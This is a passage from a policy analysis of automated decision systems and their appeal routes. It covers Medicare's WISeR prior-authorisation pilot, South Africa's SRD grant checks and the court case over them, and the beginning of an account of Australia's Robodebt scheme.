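The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue it until the end of 2031. It covers 13 treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. According to KFF, about 207,500 people in the six states had at least one of these treatments in 2024.

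For several years, Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drove two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). He had to go home and come back about a month later.

The pilot uses Medicare's existing written coverage criteria, but CMS invited the companies to use AI, including machine learning, to judge whether a patient's records meet them. The public knows little about how this software works or what data the companies trained it on. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 to find out, and most of the detailed evidence about the pilot comes from that lawsuit.

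### From request to appeal

Suppose a woman in New Jersey has severe incontinence and her doctor recommends an implanted nerve stimulator. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor sends a request and her medical records to Genzeon, the company responsible for New Jersey. Genzeon first checks the paperwork. If her Medicare number is missing, for example, it can dismiss the request without considering the medical question.

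Genzeon then uses software and clinicians to compare the records with the coverage criteria. If it approves the treatment, the approval lasts 120 days. If it intends to refuse, a clinician must first review the request and confirm that it doesn't meet the criteria. In Baum and Laux's terms, the clinician is a gate only for refusals. Software can approve a request immediately, and the head of Humata, the pilot's company in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that this happens in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval.

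CMS's guide sets no minimum time for the clinician's review and does not require the clinician to read the records before seeing the software's conclusion. A clinician who hurries through the review and agrees with the software every time could therefore satisfy the rule.

The company is supposed to answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. A refusal letter has to explain the decision in detail and describe how to contest it. The doctor can then resubmit the request with better records as many times as necessary, and each time can ask for a "peer-to-peer" review, a conversation with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition. The company must decide during that conversation or within the next 24 hours.

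The peer-to-peer conversation looks like the most useful check in the process, because the clinician can question someone who has examined the patient, much as Allegheny's screeners could question a caller. At the compulsory sign-off, the clinician has the same file as the software. But the conversation happens only after a refusal, and only if the treating doctor finds time to ask for it.

A formal appeal is much harder to reach. Patients and doctors can appeal only after Medicare refuses to pay a bill, so the woman would have to get the stimulator first. Her doctor would then send the bill, Medicare would reject it because of the earlier refusal, and either of them could then appeal. KFF calculates that Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for a visit involving a stimulator in 2024, and someone would risk being left with a bill of roughly that size. For most patients, the realistic remedy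 is to resubmit the request, which is decided by the same company that refused it.

A doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient straight away. Medicare then holds the bill while the company asks for records, which the doctor has 45 days to supply. The patient doesn't have to wait, but the doctor treats them without knowing whether Medicare will pay. CMS also planned to start exempting reliable doctors in July 2026. To qualify, they must have sent at least ten requests in an assessment period and had at least 90% approved. This should reduce the work of checking cases that are nearly all correct.

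### What a refusal is worth

CMS pays the companies for refusals and nothing for approvals. It starts with a benchmark, the average amount that Medicare spends on a visit for that treatment in the area. It reduces this by the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the company can't take credit for those savings. The company gets 25% of what remains, adjusted for quality:

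Payment = benchmark × (1 − earlier refusal rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

If the benchmark for the woman's stimulator is $17,200 and the earlier refusal rate is 10% (an invented figure), the company can earn up to $3,870 by refusing the request. The company loses this money if it approves a resubmission sent within 120 days, or if the woman or her doctor wins an appeal. CMS can take the payment back even if the appeal succeeds much later.

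CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* presents several of these rules as safeguards against wrongful refusals. A clinician reviews every refusal, CMS audits the companies, and a company earns nothing for a refusal that is overturned. A company can collect only one payment per patient for a given treatment, however many times it refuses, and has to cover the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS argues that this encourages companies to make the right decision the first time.

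Whether the company profits from wrongful refusals depends on the price of the treatment. If handling a successful resubmission costs the company $200 (also an invented figure) and doctors get 60% of wrongful refusals of the $17,200 stimulator reversed, the company earns $3,870 on each of the other 40% and loses $200 on each reversal. It therefore earns an average of $1,428 per wrongful refusal, compared with nothing for an approval. Wrongful refusals would lose money only if doctors reversed more than 95% of them.

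The same rules deter wrongful refusals much better when the treatment is cheap. If the benchmark is $600, a refusal earns the company at most $135, and the company loses money once doctors reverse just over 40% of its wrongful refusals. The safeguard weakens as treatments get more expensive and patients become less able to pay for them privately.

The quality adjustment doesn't change this much. A company that scores at least 85% on measures such as accuracy and timeliness keeps its full payment, one that scores from 60% to 84% keeps 95%, and one that scores lower keeps 90%. A company that fell from the top band to the bottom could make up the lost income by increasing its paid refusals by about 11%. CMS's power to withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot is a more serious threat, which these calculations don't include.

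Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each procedure, which gives them a financial reason to recommend too many, so it is reasonable to argue for paying someone to resist unnecessary treatment. But Medicare already had reviewers with no financial stake in the outcome. The regional contractors that normally process its claims are paid the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

The formula also describes only what the company earns. It doesn't show how the company pays its clinicians, or that any of them has refused a treatment for money. A clinician on a fixed salary may never think about the formula, but managers who think about it can still affect the result by setting how many files each clinician must finish a day.

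The largest saving on these treatments will probably come from a price cut rather than from reviewing patients' files. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of Medicare's spending on the pilot's treatments in 2024, mainly because their prices had soared. On the day the pilot began, CMS also introduced a fixed nationwide price of $127.28 per square centimetre for most of them, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. KFF reports that CMS expects this to cut spending on them by nearly 90%. The fixed price is a change at the design stage, and it applies to every patient without making any of them wait for a decision.

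### Late letters and high refusal rates

EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 others on 27 October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The second batch included letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson) describes the letters and the companies' replies.

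| State and company | Problem that CMS raised | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | On 6 February, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
| Arizona, Zyter | By 27 February, CMS had learned that doctors and patients had received no decision letters | Joined the pilot about a month late; the faults were technical and didn't affect clinical review; met deadlines from 28 February |
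| Washington, Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of refusal that CMS questioned | None in the release |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | The online portal still didn't work on 5 February, a month after its original deadline | None in the release |

Zyter's reply addresses only part of the problem. Even if its clinicians judged every case correctly, a doctor who hasn't received a letter doesn't know what to correct or how to ask for a peer-to-peer review, and an approval is of little use until the clinic hears about it.

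The companies missed the three-day limit elsewhere too. EFF found late responses to a significant number of requests in the first few months, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. A rushed launch is a better explanation for these delays than the payment rule, under which a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't answered. CMS started the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and Innovaccer that this was too soon.

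About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available". This would have removed Ohio's safeguard against unnecessary treatment, while patients there still depended on a portal that didn't work. In March, Ohio doctors complained of weeks-long waits. One reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that accompanies a request.

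Refusal rates varied widely between companies, though the published figures are incomplete. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In Texas, Cohere Health initially approved about 62% of requests, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* summarises these Texas figures and notes that Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90%.

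The Texas figures are some of the more encouraging evidence about the clinicians. They approved about 58% of the requests that hadn't gone through at first, so they were clearly doing more than signing refusals. But they weren't necessarily overruling the software, because Cohere has said that its technology approves requests and never refuses them. If so, the physicians were deciding cases that the software had left open.

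Virtix's high refusal rate could mean that the pilot is working, since CMS chose these treatments because it suspected that doctors overused them. It could also reflect missing paperwork, because a company may refuse a request for technical errors. Still, doctors in Texas and Washington applied under the same national programme, and it seems unlikely that their requests differed enough to explain refusal rates of 16% and more than 50%. An independent review of a random sample of refusals from each state would show how much of the difference came from the companies.

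### What the delays did to patients

The most detailed account of what happened to patients comes from Washington State. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026, and Senator Maria Cantwell's office published the results in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. The report describes this once as the wait for approval and once as the time to complete the procedure, so the figure is best read as a rough measure of the whole delay.

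The University of Washington's hospital system separately reported that it waited an average of 15 to 20 days for an answer to both urgent and ordinary requests. Nearly 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections. Hospitals in the survey also said they had hired staff or added hours to handle the requests. That expense is part of the cost of this form of oversight, but Medicare's own accounts won't include it.

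These figures come from hospitals that lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment, and from a Democratic senator who opposes the pilot, so there is reason for caution about the exact numbers. But CMS's own letters and status reports describe the same kind of delay, so the sources' interests aren't a good reason to dismiss the figures.

One of the patients in Cantwell's report is Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. Virtix's process refused him a spinal injection on 4 March, although Medicare had previously paid for the treatment without significant delay. He couldn't drive or leave the house, and cancelled an anniversary cruise with his wife. He tried to pay for the injection himself, but the provider wouldn't let him while it was contesting the refusal. The approval came on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. Once he had the injection,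 he could walk again.

Edgerly got the correct decision, and CMS's guide provides no other redress for a patient in his position. The company loses its payment for the refusal, but he gets none of that money.

In other reports in the records, an Ohio clinic described patients calling its offices "crying in pain", and a doctor said three patients wept while waiting for news about an operation on fractured vertebrae. These reports show that some people suffered during the delays, but not how many or whether anyone had lasting damage. As Hanson points out, the letters from CMS don't establish that patients lost medically necessary care or show what happened to individuals.

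CMS has said it will monitor adverse events, hospital admissions and deaths among patients in the pilot, according to Federal Budget IQ. Those results would be informative only if compared with results for similar patients in states without the pilot. They should also include people who gave up on a treatment after a refusal, because complaint records don't include them.

### Congress and the missing submission

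In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS's notice launching the pilot was legally a rule, because it substantially affected the rights and obligations of doctors and patients. CMS should therefore have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. Hanson reports that GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies.

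GAO's finding didn't stop the pilot, but it let opponents use a faster repeal procedure that a Senate minority can't block with a filibuster. Democrats introduced a repeal resolution later that month. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate rejected it on 16 July in a party-line vote of 46 to 50. If both chambers had passed the resolution, it would still have needed the president's signature.

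Opposition came mostly from Democrats, but in June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that let the pilot continue and expires on 11 December 2026. On 8 December, Congress was still trying to pass a government funding bill with a package of health measures (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Year-end health deal's winners and losers*), so it had not yet used that bill to end the pilot. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

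The outcome matters beyond the present 13 treatments because a CMS planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists possible additions such as cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. A three-week wait is miserable for a patient who needs a steroid injection, and it could be fatal for a patient who needs some of these other services.

### Why successful appeals don't reveal the error rate

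Medicare Advantage's private plans have far more experience with refusals and appeals. In 2024, according to KFF's latest annual count, they wholly or partly refused about 4.1 million prior authorisation requests, or 7.7% of those they decided. Patients or doctors appealed about 11.5% of the refusals, and the plans wholly or partly reversed about 81% of those appealed.

The 81% figure covers only refusals that people appealed, which aren't a random sample, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be lower or higher. A doctor with a strong case and complete records is more likely to appeal than one who expects to lose, which would make appealed refusals wrong more often than the rest. The bias can also run the other way, because some patients with excellent cases are too ill to appeal, don't know that they can, or find another treatment first.

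The figures leave a very wide range. About 470,000 refusals went to appeal and the plans reversed about 380,000, which is 9.3% of all refusals. Nobody reviewed the other 3.6 million. If *u* is the unknown share of those that were wrong, and for simplicity every appeal reached the right answer, then:

Share of all refusals that were wrong = 9.3% + 88.5% × *u*

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Share of all refusals that were wrong |
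|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 40% | 45% |
| 81% | 81% |
| 100% | 98% |

The same appeal statistics are consistent with every row of the table. An 81% success rate for appeals could come from a plan that makes few mistakes and faces well-chosen appeals, or from one that refuses almost everyone wrongly. Even a reversal doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the doctor may have added a test result missing from the original request.

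At least 380,000 requests ended in a different answer because someone appealed. But if even one in ten of the unappealed refusals was wrong, about 360,000 people or their doctors accepted a wrong decision, nearly as many as won on appeal.

Appeal figures from WISeR would be even less representative, because a provider has to deliver the treatment before an appeal can begin. Figures on successful resubmissions would be less skewed, but they would still include only patients whose doctors tried again after a refusal.

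Independent clinicians could find the error rate by deciding again a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody contested. About 1,070 files would be enough to estimate a company's error rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. At an invented cost of $200 a file, that would be $214,000 per company. CMS already audits the companies' decisions, and in June Democrats in Congress wrote to ask it for more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). If CMS drew its audit samples this way and published the results, it could find out whether Virtix was rejecting waste or patients like Edgerly, without waiting for any of them to appeal.

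## South Africa's relief grant: appeals that repeat the automated check

Doctors in Medicare's pilot can resubmit a refused request with better records, but South Africa's appeal rules have for years barred people who are refused the Social Relief of Distress grant from submitting evidence they didn't supply when they first applied.

The government introduced the grant in May 2020 to help adults who lost their livelihoods in the pandemic, and has extended it repeatedly. It pays R370 a month (R350 until April 2024) to people aged 18 to 60 whose income is no more than R624 a month. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The grant and the income limit are both well below the food poverty line of R855 (allAfrica, 2026, *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*), so someone with an income of R700 a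 month is below the poverty line but does not qualify.

### How the checks refuse people

The Minister of Social Development's *Regulations Relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress, 2022* require people to apply online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then looks for signs of other income in government databases, including those of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. It also asks the banks how much money has come into the applicant's account. It repeats both checks every month.

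The automated checks match data under fixed rules. Searching a list for a name and comparing a total with R624 doesn't require machine learning, although the headline of allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026) calls it AI. No one checks each result before it takes effect. Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, described the bank check as fully automated.

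Suppose a man's unemployment insurance payments have run out, but the fund's database still lists him as receiving them. The software finds a match and rejects his application. The bank check is supposed to take precedence when it disagrees with the database, which should help him if his account is empty. But grant applicants gave evidence, which the state didn't contest, that SASSA had refused people because of such matches without checking whether the record was correct.

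A woman in the same street has no job either. Her cousin sends her R800 to buy school shoes and a bus ticket for his daughter. The bank check shows the R800 coming in but not what it was for, so SASSA counts it as her income and refuses her the grant for that month.

The rule can also wrongly pass applicants, because the regulations require each of an applicant's bank accounts to be below the threshold, but not the total. A person who receives R600 in each of two accounts passes, while the woman with R800 in one account fails. The checks compare an exact amount with R624, but that amount can be a poor measure of what someone has to live on.

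### An appeal without evidence

A refused applicant has 90 days to appeal, again online. The appeal goes to an Independent Tribunal appointed by the minister. The tribunal must reassess SASSA's decision "against the available information at its disposal" and either confirm it or set it aside. It has 90 days to decide and must give reasons.

The rule on evidence undermines what otherwise looks like a reasonable post-decision review. People who appeal "may not submit any evidence or information" that SASSA didn't have when they applied. Twala noted that the online application doesn't let applicants upload anything beyond what it asks for. The man learns that an old insurance record is the problem only when SASSA refuses him, and by then it is too late to send the letter showing that his payments stopped.

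A second check can correct a mistake only if it uses different information or applies a different rule. If the tribunal checks the same applicant against the same out-of-date database, it will get the same answer, however independent its members are. Allegheny's screeners could correct a faulty score because they could open the family's original records. In South Africa, the appeal goes to a new decision-maker, who may have only the information used in the first check.

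Under the regulations, applicants consent to the tribunal collecting information from banks, government departments and any other institution it considers necessary, so it could ask the man's former employer or the insurance fund about him. Rerunning the check would also help if the fund had since corrected its database. But the man can't make either happen, and a tribunal with many appeals has little time to investigate for applicants who aren't allowed to help it.

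New evidence would probably be enough for the man, because nobody disputes that someone whose insurance payments have ended no longer has that income. The woman needs both a change in the rule and a chance to prove that the new rule applies to her. The government maintains that gifts and one-off payments count as income, so a letter from her cousin would only confirm that she received the R800. If the law stopped counting such payments but still barred her letter, she would lose again because a bank total doesn't show what the money was for.

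Neither change helps people who can't apply online, because they have no refusal to appeal. The government estimates that about 18.3 million people of eligible age have incomes below the threshold, and 14 million people applied in March 2023. Even if all the applicants were eligible, more than 4 million eligible people hadn't applied.

### What the error figures can and can't show

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the system in the High Court. They relied on a 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit and a National Treasury team, which suggested that the system was wrongly rejecting about 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million people. These errors might account for almost all rejections at the time.

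That estimate is rough. The researchers inferred it from how often people move in and out of work and from officials' statements that the unemployment data was more than one to two years old. They didn't re-examine a sample of refusals, and the government has since changed the income rules. But both sides accepted in court that the databases were unreliable, so a large number of wrongful refusals is plausible.

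*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, in the appeal court, the same organisations cited a 33% database error rate and said that 99% of grant appeals fail, figures they called a "massive red flag". Neither figure appears in the High Court's judgment.

The appeal failure rate depends partly on who appeals, as with Medicare Advantage, and on what the reviewer is allowed to consider. When the reviewer mostly sees the data that produced the refusal, even a 99% failure rate is weak evidence that SASSA's refusals were correct.

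The two figures are more worrying together. If the 33% means that a third of refusals are wrong, and people who appeal are typical of those refused, then 33 of every 100 appeals would come from people who should have received the grant, but only one appeal would succeed. Even if that person was entitled to the grant, the appeal system would be correcting about 3% of the errors that reached it.

### What the High Court ordered

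The two organisations filed their case in July 2023, according to *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister for Social Development*, a case page from SERI, the legal institute that represents them. The Institute for Economic Justice reports that 79 grant applicants supported the case with affidavits. Twala heard the case in October 2024 and ruled mostly in the organisations' favour on 23 January 2025.

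He deleted the "not" from the regulation that people who appeal "may not" submit new evidence, and added a few words to let people apply at SASSA's offices. He defined income as money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular money to which the person has a legal right. The R800 for school shoes would not count as either under these definitions.

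Twala's other orders went well beyond the appeal. He struck down the database and bank checks, the R624 threshold, the R370 amount and a rule that let SASSA stop paying successful applicants if the budget ran out. He told the government to plan increases in both the grant and the threshold. He also ordered SASSA to plan how to pay people it had already approved, because 10% to 15% of them weren't receiving their money each month. He allowed four months for each plan, although the state had asked for about two years.

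The organisations failed to get the court to remove two questions from the application form, which asked how people support themselves and how much money they had received, including gifts. Twala thought the questions were legitimate, provided that SASSA didn't treat every answer as income.

The order on new evidence should have been the easiest to carry out because the state had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow. Its lawyers had defended the checks by arguing that a wider appeal could deal with wrongful exclusions, misuse of the questions on the form, and conflicts between the bank and database results. That design was sensible, but people were still using the narrow appeal.

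Twala didn't think a wider appeal would be enough either, because of the delay between application and appeal. If the tribunal takes its full 90 days, a wrongly refused person goes without about three payments, or R1,110. The regulations allow SASSA to pay this later if the appeal succeeds and funds are available, but as in *Goldberg*, back pay can't buy food during the wait.

His decision to strike down both checks is harder to defend. The regulations had also allowed SASSA to use a questionnaire, but the minister deleted that provision in April 2025. If the appeal court upholds the whole order, the applicant's own declaration will be the only way left in that regulation to validate their means. The organisations had proposed a more limited alternative for the bank check, in which SASSA would report on how to fix it and disregard its results until the court was satisfied. Another option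 would be to keep both checks but treat a match as a reason to ask the applicant a question before refusing. The man could then send his letter without having to appeal.

The order would change how SASSA treats people from then on, but it didn't award back pay to those the checks had already wrongly refused. A year of the grant at the current rate is R4,440.

### The state's case, and what each change would cost

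The state argues that any system that gives out public money needs safeguards, and that a grant this large is an obvious target for fraud. The Treasury told the High Court that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably as the bank check, and that without it the state would pay people who didn't need help. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary and that the risk of abuse was huge. But he objected to safeguards that kept out eligible people to save money, and found that these checks were intended to do that. The Treasury denied this, saying the checks were meant to exclude people who weren't entitled to the grant.

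A wrongful refusal saves the government R370 a month, whether or not that is the intention, much as a Medicare contractor earns its fee from a refusal. Budgets can also come to depend on those savings. After approvals fell, the government cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion, which would have made it harder to start paying the people it had missed.

At the Supreme Court of Appeal hearing on 25 August 2026, Herman van Eeden, for the department and SASSA, said that about 15 million people were on the grant's system. He argued that replacing the automated process with one requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*).

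He has a point if a person would have to examine every case. If each check took 30 minutes, an invented figure, checking 15 million people would take 7.5 million hours a month, or the work of nearly 47,000 full-time staff. But a review that admits new evidence needs people only for the cases that applicants contest. In March 2023, SASSA approved about 8.3 million of 14 million applications, leaving roughly 5.7 million unapproved. If 10% of those applicants appealed and each appeal took 30 minutes, the reviews would take 285,000 hours, or about 150 people working for a year. At R200 an hour, also an invented figure, that would cost R57 million.

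The Treasury's much larger estimate of up to R139 billion a year is for a different change. The table lists these easily confused costs separately.

| Change | Possible cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A higher grant and a higher income threshold | R93 billion to R139 billion a year | Treasury's estimate on appeal |
| Not counting gifts, loans and other irregular payments as income | Up to R60 billion a year | The state's estimate in the High Court |
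| Paying R370 a month to 4.5 million eligible people whom the checks reject | About R20 billion a year | Calculated from the 2021 research estimate |
| Having people review 570,000 appeals | R57 million | Invented staffing figures |

The rows overlap, so adding them would be misleading. The R60 billion figure is also uncertain, because the judgment calls it the increase in one place and the new total in another. Twala considered the state's cost estimates highly speculative.

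The first two rows show the cost of wider eligibility, which a government can reasonably argue it can't afford. The Treasury's upper figure is almost four times the grant's whole budget for 2026/27, which is R36.4 billion according to BusinessTech's *Social grant changes for South Africa next week* (2026). Jason Brickhill, for the two organisations, replied that the Treasury had presented the maximum possible costs and that the organisations were asking for gradual increases. The R20 rise in 2024 would have cost about R2 billion a year, less than 1% of spending on social grants.

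The third row is different because these people already qualify. A better appeal would reach only some of them, but could still cost the government billions of rand in grants. The existing rules already require that spending, so it would be odd to count it as a fault in the appeal system. The extra administrative work in the last row is small by comparison.

But the cost could grow to R570 million if all 5.7 million refused applicants appealed, and to nearly R7 billion a year if they did so every month. This is a real danger because the same outdated record can produce a new refusal at each monthly check. A successful appeal would therefore have to correct the record, or at least stop SASSA from relying on it the next month. Otherwise the tribunal could keep overturning the man's refusals without fixing their cause, just as tribunals in Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits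 affair corrected individual cases but left the system unchanged.

Keeping the databases up to date would prevent many of these appeals. This design-stage fix would help everyone with an outdated record, including those who never appeal. It wouldn't help the woman with the R800, since her bank's information is current. The state argued that applicants should update their own details, which Twala called "absurd" because the databases belong to the government.

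### Six and a half years without a remedy

At the August hearing, the judges asked mainly about access. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices couldn't help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone", and Judge Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown, when online applications began. Gilbert Marcus, representing the Treasury, cited self-help kiosks, call centres, email assistance and outreach programmes.

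Van Eeden acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. That claim is hard to reconcile with the state's concession in the High Court and with the regulations, which still barred new evidence after the minister amended them in April 2025.

The court reserved judgment. It still hadn't ruled on 25 November 2026, when the department briefed Parliament about the grant.

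| Date | Event | Time since the grant began |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | The grant begins, with bank and database checks | – |
| August 2021 | The government introduces an electronic appeal that bars new evidence | 1 year 3 months |
| July 2023 | The two organisations file their case | 3 years 2 months |
| January 2025 | The High Court orders the government to admit new evidence | 4 years 8 months |
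| August 2026 | The Supreme Court of Appeal hears the state's appeal | 6 years 3 months |
| November 2026 | The parties are still waiting for judgment | 6 years 6 months |

Earlier lawsuits over the same grant produced results much faster. In June 2020, a month after the grant launched, a court struck down the exclusion of asylum seekers and special permit holders. In April 2022 the government cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, and approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million. Black Sash, a civil society organisation, sued in June. The government settled, and by August it had raised the threshold to R624 for everyone, without requiring anyone to win an individual appeal.

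The present case has taken longer partly because it challenges more at once and could cost much more. When the state asked for permission to appeal, the organisations wanted Twala to limit the appeal to some of his orders. He allowed an appeal against the whole judgment because he thought a partial one would delay the final outcome. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends a High Court's order, so the undisputed change to the evidence rule has had to wait while the courts settle disputes over billions of rand.

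The delay now also affects the grant's successor. The department has finished its work on a permanent income support policy, but the Treasury insisted that it wait for the judgment before seeking further approval. The department still hopes to submit the policy to Cabinet by the end of March 2027. The government has extended the current grant until March 2028.

The minister can improve the appeal without a court's permission. The amendments of April 2025, which came less than ten weeks after Twala's judgment, updated the payment dates and removed the questionnaire but kept the word "not".

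## Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair: redress that came years late

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded evidence from people, often payslips several years old, and charged them a debt if they couldn't produce it. Some people appealed and won, but each successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and the scheme ran for more than two and a half years after a tribunal first rejected its method. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, most parents had even less chance of winning an appeal, because the highest administrative court upheld the rule that was ruining them financially. Both governments are still paying compensation.

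### How averaging created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits under the name Centrelink, began Robodebt in 2015. Unemployment and student benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, and recipients had to report those earnings as they went along. The tax office, by contrast, had the total that each employer had paid a person over the year.

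Robodebt's software compared a person's income in tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency. If the tax figure was higher and the person didn't explain the difference, the software spread the annual total evenly over the fortnights of employment. It then recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that average each fortnight. The scheme used fixed rules and no machine learning.

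Suppose a fruit-packing company employs a woman all year but has shifts for her only in season. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. In the other 13 she earns nothing, reports this, and correctly receives A$550 a fortnight. In this simplified version of the benefit rules, a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and every further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

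| Each fortnight on benefit | Using her actual earnings | Using her average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |
| Total over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing and gets a bill for A$5,850. DHS could also add a 10% recovery fee, which would bring it to A$6,435.

A man with the same job and wages claims the benefit during the 13 fortnights when he is working, and hides his earnings. He is overpaid A$550 a fortnight, or A$7,150 in total. Averaging gives him the same A$5,850 debt as the woman, who did not cheat, and undercharges him by A$1,300.

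Averaging is accurate only for someone who earns roughly the same amount every fortnight, and people who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to have such steady earnings. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the later public inquiry, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

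### The officer's job passes to the recipient

DHS had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Under the old procedure, an officer looked at each mismatch, decided whether it was worth pursuing and could require the employer to hand over payroll records. Officers sometimes used averages too, but they could handle only about 20,000 cases a year. After the process was automated, DHS began as many as 20,000 a week.

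An officer who asked the fruit packer for its payroll would have seen that the woman had no wages in the fortnights when she claimed. Under Robodebt, she had to prove this herself. A letter told her to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If she ignored the letter, or had moved and never got it, the software used the average. It could do the same even if she confirmed the annual total, which was correct. To avoid the debt, she needed payslips or bank statements for the relevant fortnights, and some letters concerned wages from five or more years earlier.

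This reversed the burden of proof. Under Australian social security law, the government must have grounds to believe a debt exists before it demands payment. Robodebt treated a mismatch as sufficient grounds and left the recipient to disprove the debt.

Some people couldn't do that because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. DHS was supposed to use markers on files to exclude certain vulnerable people or give them more help, but staff applied the markers inconsistently and many lapsed. Private debt collectors then pursued some recipients, and had incentives to mention every way Centrelink could enforce a debt.

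The government did save on staff, but much of the work shifted to recipients, who did it without pay and without an officer's power to demand records from an employer.

### Five years of legal warnings

Holmes presented the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* on 7 July 2023. The failures it describes began before the launch. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging in this way would not fit the legislation. Officials could have asked Parliament to change the law or dropped the idea, but the 2015 proposal to Cabinet said no new legislation was necessary.

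The project would have been easiest to stop at that point. Nobody had yet received a letter, and only a few officials, who had the advice in front of them, needed to act. People with the right expertise had been involved at the design stage and had given the right answer, but their involvement failed as a safeguard because nothing required the project to follow that answer.

The next warnings came from post-decision review. People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which had two tiers for welfare cases. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, ruled that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. The Department of Human Services (DHS) had to show what the person had earned in the relevant fortnights, and could not make the recipient prove that the debt was wrong. Carney made several such rulings that year,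 and other members reached the same conclusion.

The AAT didn't publish first-tier decisions. DHS didn't appeal them to the second tier, where the public could have read the results. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission found that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in" the first-tier decisions and kept averaging income. DSS avoided the bad publicity that would have followed if people had known what the decisions said and how many there were.

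A recipient whose debt the tribunal had cancelled had no reason to appeal, so only DHS, which had lost, could have made the issue public by appealing. This let DHS control whether anyone else heard about the ruling.

The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission states that Robodebt targeted most of its victims after early 2017, when its "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty" had become apparent. A later court judgment put the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000. If most of them were also targeted after early 2017, acting on the first rulings would have spared more than 216,000 people.

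Another chance came in 2018, when DSS asked an outside law firm whether averaging was lawful. The firm's draft advice was that it wasn't, and the department never had the draft finalised.

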